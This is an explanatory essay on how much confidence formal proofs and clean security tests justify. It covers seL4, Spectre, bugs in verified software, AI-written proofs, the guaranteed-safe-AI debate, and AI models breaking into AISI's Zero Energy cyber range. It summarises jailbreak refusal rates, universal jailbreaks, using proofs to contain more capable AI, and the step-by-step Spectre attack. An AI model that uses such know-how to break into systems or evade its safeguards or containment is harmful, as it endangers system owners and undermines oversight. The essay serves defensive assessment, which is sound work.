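In 2009 a team in Australia finished the first proof of seL4, a small kernel. A kernel is the central part of an operating system. It controls which programs may use which memory and devices, so an attacker who breaks it usually gets the whole machine. The seL4 project now counts about 10,000 lines of verified code. Its proofs form a chain:

1. An abstract specification describes what each kernel operation does, without describing how.
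2. A proof of functional correctness shows that the kernel's code, written in the language C, does only what the specification allows.
3. A further proof shows that the binary, the machine code that the processor runs, matches the C code.
4. A separate proof shows that the specification enforces three security properties. Under integrity, no program can change data without permission. Under availability, no program can interfere with another's use of resources. Under confidentiality, no program can learn another's information without permission.

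The binary does only what the specification allows, and the specification allows no violation of the three properties, so the binary can't violate them either. The original proof, described in *seL4*, depended on the correctness of the compiler, which turns C into machine code. The later proof of the binary removed that dependence.

The original proof covered about 8,700 lines of C. It was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including work on tools and methods. Testing and early use had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and the team found another 144 while writing the proof.

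### Why the attacker's intelligence doesn't matter

Suppose a server keeps ten records for each customer, numbered 0 to 9. A customer sends a number, and the program returns that record if the number is below 10 and refuses otherwise. A 32-bit number allows about 4.3 billion possible requests. A proof can cover all of them without trying each one, by calling the number *x* and considering two cases. If *x* is below 10, the program returns one of the customer's own records. If *x* is 10 or more, it returns nothing. So no request can get another customer's record.

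The theorem has this form, where *X* is the set of all possible requests:

for every *x* in *X*, run(*x*) obeys the security policy.

The formula doesn't depend on who chose *x*, how long they took, what method they used or how much computing power they had. A novice and a thousand AI systems working together both have to send some *x* in *X*, and the theorem covers every *x* in *X*. A reduction, by contrast, covers only attackers with limited computing power.

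An attacker can send a kernel a long series of requests in any order, so a proof must cover every possible sequence. The usual method is to prove an invariant, a safety condition that holds at the start and that every operation preserves. The condition then still holds after a billion operations, however skilled the attacker who chose them. In the 100-flaw example, a proof like this would remove the hidden flaws as well as the easy ones, provided they all violated the proved property.

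A stronger attacker therefore has to look for something the theorem doesn't cover, such as an input that isn't in *X*, harm that the policy doesn't forbid, or a way to make the real machine behave differently from run(*x*).

### What the seL4 team assumes

The line between what has a proof and what people trust without one is called the verification boundary. For seL4, the developers describe it in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. They assume that:

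- about 340 lines of hand-written machine instructions are correct (the figure is for Arm processors);
- about 1,200 lines of start-up code put the kernel into the right initial state;
- the hardware works as documented and nobody has tampered with it;
- devices that can write to memory directly, as many network cards can, don't overwrite the kernel;
- for confidentiality only, the model of the hardware includes every channel through which information can leak.

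The team says that the last assumption is false, because the proof covers information stored in the kernel but not information leaked by timing. It also says that one part of the reasoning about memory depends on the team's own judgment that it has listed every necessary condition. The guarantees apply only if the owner has set up the system correctly, and only to particular configurations. For example, versions of seL4 that run on several processor cores had no complete proof when the project described its record.

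On these figures, the unproved 1,540 lines make up about 13% of the kernel. Reviewers can read 1,540 lines very carefully, but doing so would be harder for 11,500 lines and hopeless for the millions in an ordinary operating system.

The project reports no functional defects in the verified code since 2009, but small defects in every class of unverified code. The comparison is fairly good because the same developers wrote both, though the project has an interest in a clean record. A functional defect here means a departure from the specification, so the record supports the claim that the proofs are sound but doesn't show that the specification contains everything users need.

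### Spectre

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack on most modern processors that uses behavior programmers normally can't see. A processor often has to wait for data from memory. To save time, it guesses the result of a pending check from earlier results and carries on, and if the guess proves wrong, it discards the work. An attacker can use this against the server with ten records, if the program uses each record to look up something else:

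1. He sends many valid requests, so that the processor comes to expect the check to succeed.
2. He sends a very large number, which corresponds to a secret byte elsewhere in memory.
3. Before the check finishes, the processor reads the secret byte and uses it to choose which of 256 memory locations to load next.
4. The processor finds that the check failed and discards its results, but the location it loaded stays in the cache, a small, fast memory.
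5. The attacker measures how long each of the 256 locations takes to read. The fast one reveals the byte.

A program can refuse a request, as its proof requires, and still leak the secret. *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, describes Spectre, which leaks data through timing, as violating an information-flow property that researchers had proved for seL4 five years earlier. This slightly overstates the case, because NICTA (2013), the research center behind the proof, said when it presented the theorem that timing wasn't covered. The theorem remained true, but it gave no assurance against Spectre to people who had chosen seL4 to keep secrets.

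Processors had been making such guesses since the 1990s. A tester who didn't know that discarded guesses leave traces would not have found Spectre, even with unlimited time. The seL4 team had at least listed the general kind of attack in advance.

### Attacks on verified software

Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah built Csmith, which generates random C programs to test compilers. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If one version gave a different answer, its compiler was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without a warning, including CompCert, which has a proof that its output behaves as the original program allows. According to *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), they spent about six years of processor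 time testing CompCert. They found errors in its unproved front end, but none in the verified middle part, where all the other compilers had bugs.

That result covers only errors that random programs can trigger. According to *SoK*, other researchers later found two bugs in verified parts of CompCert. One went undetected because the specification was incomplete, and the other because the proof relied on a false axiom, a statement accepted without proof.

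Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified distributed systems that keep data consistent across several computers. None of the bugs were in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Eleven were in the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. Three were in specifications and two in the checking tools, including one that could make a tool approve any program. Some bugs came from false assumptions about the outside world. For instance, Chapar's proof relied on the network delivering each message once, but the system used a protocol that can lose or duplicate them.

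In a newer case, ten AI agents built a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in the proof assistant Lean and proved it correct. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on it with Anthropic's Claude. The blog's author first removed the theorems and documentation so that the existence of a proof wouldn't lead Claude to give up. This was sensible, since the reputation of the AES cipher had at first led Mythos Preview to make little effort to attack it.

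Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 runs, and found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find two bugs outside:

- The part that reads ZIP archives had no proof. It believed whatever size a file claimed to have, so a 156-byte file could make the program run out of memory and crash.
- Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs, adds 24 bytes to each request for memory. If a program asks for 2^64 − 1 bytes, the sum is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes, and the incoming data overflows them.

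The second bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. It is the more serious of the two because every proof about a Lean program assumes that the runtime is correct.

One of the library's main theorems also covers less than "proved correct" suggests. It shows that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte gives back the original. A program that only copied its input would satisfy it too. The theorem doesn't cover files that the compressor would never produce, and an attacker can send one. Lean's own rules against memory errors probably did more than this theorem to limit what the fuzzers found.

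### Thirteen flaws in two cryptographic libraries

The company Cryspen develops libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library, and hpke-rs, a related library for encrypting messages. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in the two libraries. Nine were in unverified code and four were in the specifications and proofs.

One of the nine was in replacement code for Arm processors that lack certain instructions. It passed the wrong arguments to a hash function, which led to wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures, according to GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025), a public security notice. Another was in the counter that keeps hpke-rs from encrypting two messages with the same number. The program checked this 32-bit counter against a 96-bit limit, which it could never reach. After about 4.3 billion messages, or about 50 days at 1,000 messages a second, the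 counter returned to zero and numbers repeated, which is the mistake behind KRACK.

A week after the first findings, Cryspen's co-founder Karthikeyan Bhargavan replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He accepted that verified libraries have bugs and said that they nearly always appear in the unverified parts. HACL\*, an older library he had worked on, contains 135,000 lines generated from verified code and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years its developers twice found errors in the specifications, but users more commonly found bugs in the connecting code. He also said that libcrux was an early release and that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code.

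Kobeissi's company then searched the verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which uses another name for Cryspen, describes three errors in the part for ML-KEM, a post-quantum method of agreeing on a key. The simplest is a rounding mistake. ML-KEM shrinks numbers between 0 and 3,328 to *d* bits and later expands them again. To expand *x*, a program should calculate

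(3329 × *x* + 2^(*d*−1)) / 2^*d*

and drop the fraction. The specification had 1,664 where 2^(*d*−1) belongs, apparently copied from the formula above it. For *d* = 1 and *x* = 0, the correct answer is 0 and the specification gave 832.

The program itself used the right formula, so a proof that it matched the specification should have failed. Nobody noticed because the build system accepted that proof without checking it. Another error was a lemma stating that 12-bit values, which go up to 4,095, fit in one bit. The developers had put its file on a list of slow proofs, which the system skipped by default, and Symbolic Software found no automatic run that enabled the checks. Cryspen's documentation still listed the file as fully verified, and Bhargavan had written that every change must be verified again before Cryspen accepts it.

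Anyone can check the arithmetic, and it supports Kobeissi, although his company sells security audits and each side in the dispute accused the other of acting badly. By early March, Cryspen had fixed two more flaws he reported in its signature code and credited him, according to Symbolic Software (2026). Bhargavan is still right that the proofs had value. In the three ML-KEM cases the running code was correct, so the errors did not directly help an attacker, but they left customers with less evidence than they thought they had.

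Kobeissi found the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but Amazon ran its proofs automatically and documented more clearly what they covered. Buyers can ask vendors to do both.

### Which failures help a stronger attacker

The bugs from these studies fall into four groups.

| Software | Wrong specification | False assumption | Unproved neighboring code | Faulty proof or checking tool |
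|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three distributed systems (Fonseca and colleagues) | 3 | – | 11 | 2 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs (Kobeissi) | 3 | – | 9 | 1 |
| zlib in Lean (kirancodes.me) | – | 1 | 1 | – |

The groups overlap because neighboring code often causes failures by breaking an assumption of the proof, and one of the wrong specifications in libcrux was used as an axiom. The counts also reflect where people searched, so they don't show how common each failure is in verified software generally. Even so, 21 of the 31 bugs were in code that nobody had proved correct.

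A faster attacker gains the most from the unproved code around verified code. Its flaws are ordinary, like the hundreds that AI systems found in browsers and other software in 2026. The owner can search for them with the same AI tools and has less code to search than in an unverified system.

False assumptions in a proof help attackers with new methods the most. Attackers and defenders can both use a list of the assumptions to decide where to look, but only someone who understands the hardware better than the people who modeled it can find another flaw like Spectre.

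A wrong specification helps an attacker only if the program follows it. A proof that the program does so confirms that the program has the flaw on every input where the specification is wrong, and testers who compare the two will see no difference. Finding such a flaw requires a good understanding of what users need. AI systems that read both standards and code quickly may become good at this, which would help both attackers and defenders.

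Even when a proof is faulty, an attacker still has to find a flaw in the program. The faulty proof may help him by leading testers to look elsewhere, as the proof of OCB2 did for 14 years.

### Proofs written by AI

Few owners can pay for 20 person-years of work on 10,000 lines of code, so developers have usually proved only a small core. AI is now greatly reducing the work that proofs require. Lean FRO (2026), the organization that develops Lean, describes a proof about a safety checker for the programming language Move. The proof took 27 working days with Claude's help, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. In mathematics, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of the 353 open problems it tried, for a few hundred dollars per problem, as reported in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*. Software rarely comes with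 a specification as short and exact as the statements of those problems.

The largest example so far dates from November 2026, when Google DeepMind used AlphaProof Code to prove security properties of the encryption library in Signal, a messaging app whose protocol WhatsApp also uses. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that AlphaProof Code's agents worked on the compiled Arm version, so the proof does not rely on the compiler being correct. During the four-week project, the agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the protocol and 5.3 million to connect it with the machine code.

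To check that the system could tell good code from bad, the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the library. In both cases the system proved that the altered version was insecure, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Such a proof is stronger evidence than a failed attempt to prove the code secure, which may only mean that the AI didn't find a proof. But two known bugs are a small test, and it has the usual weakness of tests with planted flaws.

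The actual saving is unknown because Google wouldn't disclose the cost and the team had a head start from earlier work on smaller parts of the code (Infobae, *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado*, 2026). The project also didn't cover the whole app. Tom's Hardware notes that a proof like this probably wouldn't catch an altered app that copied messages before encrypting them.

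When proofs take little effort to produce, most of the work shifts to the specification. The DeepMind team said it spent most of its effort on specifications, and experts reviewed every one. The agents also marked about 1% of the codebase for people to check. If "codebase" means the Lean code, that 1% is still more than 60,000 lines. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports the same shift on a smaller scale. Most of the human labor went into definitions and statements, because no proof assistant can check whether a formal statement means what its author intended.

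According to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the DeepMind researchers, warned against letting AI write both the goals and the proofs, comparing this to sitting an exam you wrote yourself. He is right to worry, because an AI system told to write code that provably meets a specification would reproduce the specification's errors. In libcrux, programmers wrote the code separately from the faulty specification, and the code was correct.

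Proofs can still find flaws that testers miss. When Apple verified the post-quantum algorithms in a library that runs on more than 2.5 billion devices, it found that an early version lacked a step and in rare cases gave wrong results. Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026) says that ordinary tests would probably not have caught this. As proofs become easier to produce, developers can extend them to connecting code and archive readers, where most of the bugs in the table were. But the Signal proof also depends on an agent-written model of the Arm processor, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't make such a model complete.

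### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Since a proof covers every attacker, some researchers want to use proofs to control AI systems more capable than people. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that this is the only reliable way to control them, because even a superintelligent system can't do what is mathematically impossible. People wouldn't have to understand or trust the AI that writes a proof, since a small, simple program can check the proof.

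*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, 2024) describes three parts that a safety guarantee needs. A world model predicts how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The world model can include uncertainty, and the proof can then give an upper limit on the probability of harm.

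Critics doubt that anyone can write the first two parts for the physical world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that a proof is about symbols and is only as good as their match with reality. One of his examples is a machine that makes DNA. To prove that it can never produce anything harmful, someone would need a model of what any DNA sequence might do in a human body, and biologists are far from having one. He also pointed out that people have to measure the state of the world accurately before they can apply a model to it.

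Supporters can respond by proving a more modest claim, such as that the machine makes only sequences on an approved list. This is practical and would stop many attacks, including some that nobody has thought of. But the proof wouldn't show that everything on the list is harmless, so safety would still depend on the judgment of the people who wrote the list.

Spectre is evidence for the critics' view. People design, document and mass-produce processors, yet the usual models of them still left out behavior that attackers could exploit. A model of a city or a human body would surely leave out far more. The seL4 developers, who have good reason to promote proofs, warn that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world". A probability limit doesn't avoid the problem, because it is calculated within the model and can't include effects that the modelers didn't know about.

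The supporters have a stronger case when what needs protecting is software, such as the barrier that keeps an AI system inside a test environment. The specification can be short, and a proof would hold even against an AI better at finding flaws than any tester. Supporters have begun with software. Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation is working with Signal and Lean FRO to verify Signal's protocol and its code.

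Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber have also suggested a physical test case, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. The proof would have to start from a model of how the metal parts move, and a skilled lockpicker would look for wear, bending or sounds that the model leaves out.

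## How much confidence the evidence allows

Any argument that a system is secure may, like the proof about the lock, leave out something nobody has noticed. An owner has to allow for that when he says how confident he is.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined calculations that give a catastrophe a very low probability. They point out that such a figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

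P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose experts put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the possible flaw alone adds a one in a million chance of disaster. That is nearly all the risk, so a more precise calculation would hardly change the total.

When there is an attacker, P(*X* | not *A*) is usually much higher. An asteroid is no more likely to hit the Earth because an astronomer made a mistake, but an attacker looks for the designer's mistakes. The cautious choice is to count an unsound argument as certain failure. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out the result. If an expert has a doubt of *x* about the claim that the chance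 of failure is at most *y*, the total chance is at most

*x* + *y* − *xy*.

If a security argument puts the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, the total chance of failure is 0.00101, or about 1 in 990, counting an unsound argument as a certain failure. Lowering the 1 in 100,000 to one in a billion would still leave the total at about 1 in 1,000.

Few security arguments deserve even that much trust. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 and 10 of every 1,000 biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Journals don't retract every paper with a serious error, so the true error rate is higher. The security proof for OCB2, an authenticated encryption scheme, contained an error that nobody noticed for 14 years.

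This limit is strict, but Bishop and colleagues show that it loosens quickly as a system works without failing. An expert who is 99% sure that the chance of failure per use is below 1 in 2,000 must at first assume a chance of about 1 in 95. After 50 uses without a failure, the expert can assume about 1 in 1,700. However, those uses have to be representative of later ones. A month of use by ordinary customers isn't representative of attacks, so a security team can't use it to lower its estimate in this way.

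Strigini (2025) suggests another way to reduce the total. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that the chance of an accident is 1 in 10 million, and thinks it could be 1 in 100 if he is wrong. The total is about 1 in 1,000. If he knows other facts that support a "backup claim" of 1 in 10,000 even if his main argument fails, the total falls to about 1 in 100,000. A bank's main claim might be that no intruder can reach its payment system, and its backup claim might be that staff would stop any large transfer they hadn't confirmed by telephone. The backup helps only if it doesn't depend on the same assumptions as the main claim.

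### Two clean tests with the same blind spot

Ord and colleagues say that a second argument reduces the doubt left by the first if the two are independent. Safety engineers have long used this idea. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood compare it to the saying that two heads are better than one. Two tests' chances of error can be multiplied only if their errors are independent.

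Suppose each of two teams misses 10% of serious flaws. If they miss flaws independently, both miss only 1%. But suppose 8% of serious flaws can be found only by a method that neither team knows. Each team then misses about 2.2% of the others, and the share that both miss is

8% + 92% × (2.2%)² ≈ 8.04%.

The second team reduced the missed share from 10% to 8%, but a hundred more teams like these would leave it at 8%. The owner would do better to pay for one team with different methods.

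In 2026, AISI tested AI models on Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional research company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI built the network with the American security company SpecterOps, did not deliberately include a way in, and had Britain's NCSC help review the design. The NCSC found no complete route to the target, according to a summary cited in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol didn't find one either, but two later OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, got in on every run they completed.

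Part of the reason was a misconfigured router. It let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI's own review had missed the error. The designers and reviewers were capable, but they probably checked for many of the same things.

### When layers multiply

An attacker's chance of getting through several layers of defense is his chance of beating the first, times his chance of beating the second *given that he has beaten the first*, and so on. Suppose there are three layers and each stops 90% of attackers.

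| Attacker | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers fail independently | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Skill that beats the first layer also helps against the others | 10% | 50% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Stronger attacker, independent layers | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |

In the last row, the attacker is five times as likely to beat any one layer, but 125 times as likely to beat all three. A combination of layers that looks excellent against today's testers can therefore lose most of its strength against a better attacker.

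Layers of protection work best together when they fail for different reasons. Bishop and colleagues describe the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain, which has a software protection system and a simpler hardware one. Either can protect the plant. In the early 1990s, experts couldn't agree that the software would fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. The regulators reviewed the whole plant and accepted a rate of 1 in 1,000 for the software, partly because the hardware system supported a stronger reliability claim. Later tests of the software were consistent with that figure.

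Zero Energy had several layers of defense, including a separate workstation for administrators, encrypted or signed traffic inside the network, and software that monitored each machine for attacks. But all of them were technical, and a model good at analyzing protocols, operating systems and cryptography could work through them one after another.

Zero Energy had no security team watching its network, so Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the results aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The results also don't show that such a team would have stopped the attacks. Haigh thinks attacks like these are detectable, but that detection helps only if the defenders react in time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a team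 that reads its alerts the next morning would be too late to stop it.

### What a safety case has to say about the attacker

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra write in *The future of goal-based assurance cases* that most regulations for critical systems require a documented case of this kind, and that these cases increasingly consist of claims, arguments and evidence. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright say in *Confidence* (2007) that a case should support its claim at a particular level of confidence.

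A hospital's security case might claim that no outsider can read its patients' records. It would divide this claim into smaller ones, such as that outsiders can't log in and that stolen disks are unreadable, and give evidence for each. It would also have to show that together they cover every way of reaching the records, which is usually the hardest part.

A case about accidents can often use records of how frequently parts fail. No such records exist for an attacker nobody has met, so a security case has to say which attacker it is about. It should state:

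- where the attacker starts and what he knows about the system;
- how much time, money and computing power he has, which AI model he uses and how often he can try;
- what counts as success;
- what the defenders do during the attack;
- when the owner will repeat the assessment, and what would make him do it sooner.

A Common Criteria score covers much of the first two items in a single number, but it says nothing about the defenders' response.

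### How people worded their claims in 2026

Public claims about AI models in 2026 varied greatly in how much detail they gave about the tests behind them. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 and concluded that it could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone told it to and gave it access to the network. They based this on one success in ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, and listed the ways in which the simulated network was easier to attack than a real one.

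CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to jailbreak than the other open-weight Chinese models it had tested. For anyone worried about a skilled attacker, that comparison matters less than two limits CAISI noted. It had tested only jailbreaks made through prompts, and people who run the model on their own computers can get around its safeguards anyway.

OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is useful because it shows that the share of requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. But OpenAI doesn't say in that sentence who wrote the attacks, how long those people spent on them or what they knew about the safeguards. The 91.5% figure also can't be used to predict how well an attacker who writes new jailbreaks would do. Even with attacks no better than those in the tests,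 an attacker would have about an even chance of getting at least one request through in eight tries, if the tries were independent.

The table compares these sentences as a reader might quote them, not the full reports around them.

| Claim | Tester | Effort named | Access named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy | AISI | 12 runs, median 15.4 hours | inside the network, no login details |
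| Kimi K3 can attack weak networks | UK AISI / CAISI | 10 runs, up to 100 million tokens each | initial network access |
| GLM-5.2 resists jailbreaks better than some rivals | CAISI | none | prompts only |
| GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of jailbreak requests | OpenAI | none | none |

OpenAI also mentioned "intensive automated red-teaming" but gave no figure for it, so readers can't compare it with the 1,700 hours that named outside testers and paid attackers spent on Anthropic's newer classifiers.

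Testers can learn more about a defense's strength by breaking it than by failing to break it. In December 2025, AISI reported that it had found some way around the safeguards of every system it had tested. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. A developer can use those hours as a rough estimate of the effort the attack takes, whereas a report that testers found nothing gives only a lower limit on that effort.

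Stating what remains uncertain also shows what to test next. In April 2026, AISI wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether Claude Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and that it planned to simulate such systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Zero Energy provided some of the missing evidence.

### When a clean test expires

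A company that tests its network with the best closed AI model is temporarily using a stronger attacker than most criminals have. That advantage ends when somebody releases an equally capable open-weight model. In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The estimate depends on only two open-weight models, and the seven months come from a small number of simulated networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence than its larger set of short tasks. The real gap may be slightly smaller, because AISI didn't try to maximize the open models' performance. It may also grow if open models don't repeat the sudden gains that closed models made in April 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry measured the gap differently for a newer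 model, GLM-5.3, and got a similar result.

The gap also depends on the measure used. On AISI's easier simulated network, The Last Ones, Kimi K3 was three months behind Mythos Preview in completing the whole attack at least once. It was about five months behind in the average number of steps completed, a measure on which it roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6.

Price matters too, because an attacker can run a cheaper model more times on the same budget. By AISI's figures, a full run on that network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it 71 times for the price of one Opus run.

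GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026. If AISI's estimate still holds, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. That fits Haigh's forecast, reported by Diario TI, that open-weight models will become able to break into a network like Zero Energy during 2027. An owner whose system survives an attack by GPT-6.2 Astra should therefore plan to repeat the test by mid-March.

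Those months protect him only against people who depend on open models. A government with its own models, or a criminal who has found a way around a closed model's safeguards, doesn't have to wait.

A new closed model can make a clean result out of date even sooner. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol hadn't identified in widely used software and mobile systems. Forecasts don't help much either. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A model solved the test the first time AISI used it. The NCSC now advises organizations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

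### Attackers far beyond any tester

A lag of some months helps with planning against attackers slightly better than today's. People disagree much more over what anyone can claim about an attacker far more capable than any human or existing AI.

In his dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist about AI, contrasts people who block the attacks they can imagine with people who design a system so that its security depends on as few assumptions as possible. Taken to its limit, his argument implies that no test by weaker parties can justify confidence, because testers try the attacks they can think of and a much smarter attacker would use one that they can't think of.

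The formula for an unsound argument supports his advice about assumptions. If an argument needs 20 independent assumptions and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 82%, compared with 97% for an argument that needs three.

But a clean test can't be completely worthless, because if finding a flaw would make an owner less confident, finding none must make him at least slightly more confident. Suppose he thinks there is a 95% chance that a superhuman attacker could get in. If his testers would find an existing way in 30% of the time, a clean test lowers his estimate only to 93%. If they would find it 90% of the time, his estimate falls to 66%. So Yudkowsky is nearly right when the system is complicated and the testers are much weaker than the attacker, but too pessimistic when the system is small and the testers are very good.

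People who write safety cases can reply that owners have to make decisions no matter how good the evidence is. The regulators of Sizewell B had to either license the reactor or refuse, and they could decide sensibly because they had a limited claim and the reactor had a second protection system. Owners can also use bounded, dated claims to decide what to repair and when to test again. For an attacker only slightly stronger than the testers, a curve like the one Panfilov and colleagues fitted may even give a rough success rate.

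A superhuman attacker would be stronger than any attacker used in tests so far, and system owners may not notice when attackers exceed the level they tested against. AISI employs some of the best evaluators in the world, yet it misjudged how long Zero Energy would last. AISI discovered its mistake during a test, but a company might not discover a similar mistake until it is attacked.

Others trust only a proof or the removal of the route an attacker would use. Their best argument is that intelligence doesn't help an attacker use a route that isn't there. Nobody can steal records that a hospital has deleted, or attack a machine over the Internet if it has no connection. Part of Haigh's advice to organizations after Zero Energy was to take services off the Internet if they don't need to be there, and to disconnect old systems that nobody can repair or monitor.

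However, an owner can be wrong about whether a route has been closed. Zero Energy's router was supposed to keep the attacker's machine away from the internal servers, but it didn't. Most useful systems also need some routes, since doctors have to be able to read patients' records. Critics of guaranteed safe AI point out a related weakness in proofs, which cover only what somebody put into the model.

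Removing a route is still the best choice when the owner can do without it, because fewer assumptions can then be wrong. The owner needs bounded claims about the routes he has to keep, and no evidence available today would justify a numerical estimate of the risk from an attacker far more capable than everyone who has tested them.

### A bounded claim for Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and the press reports about it contain nearly everything needed for such a claim. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. For the calculation, suppose that GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 runs and failed them all. The owner of the network could then write:

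As of 1 December 2026, this network resists GPT-5.6 Sol but not GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra. The testers turned off the models' cyber safeguards and the Internet connection. Each model started on a machine that could reach internal servers but had no login details. No one helped the models, and only automatic software defended the network. Credential Guard, which protects login secrets in Windows, was off, and the security updates dated from before September 2026. A run succeeded if the model obtained the stored, scrambled form of the research administrator's password. With 95% confidence in each case, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds in fewer than 22% of such runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in more than 78%. This claim does not cover attackers who start outside the network, people working with a model, larger budgets or newer models. It expires when the network changes or on 15 March 2027, whichever comes first.

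The 22% comes from the same reasoning as the rule of three. A model with a 22% success rate would fail all 12 runs about 5% of the time. If the owner counts that remaining 5% of doubt as certain success for the model, the cautious formula gives 0.05 + 0.22 − 0.011, or about a 26% chance that the next run succeeds. An attacker with a 22% success rate and ten runs would have a 92% chance of getting in at least once. So even if Sol were the best model in the world, 12 failed runs would not justify leaving the network as it is.

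The claim about GPT-6.2 Astra is more useful, because the owner can learn from it that he has to act and by when. The median run cost $168, so price won't keep many attackers away once they have a model this good. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026), so a better-equipped attacker could probably succeed faster or more cheaply. Before March the owner should correct the router, turn on Credential Guard, install the missing updates and arrange for people to respond to alarms within an hour or two at any time of day. He should then run the strongest model he can get against the repaired network, from both outside and inside, while the response team is working.
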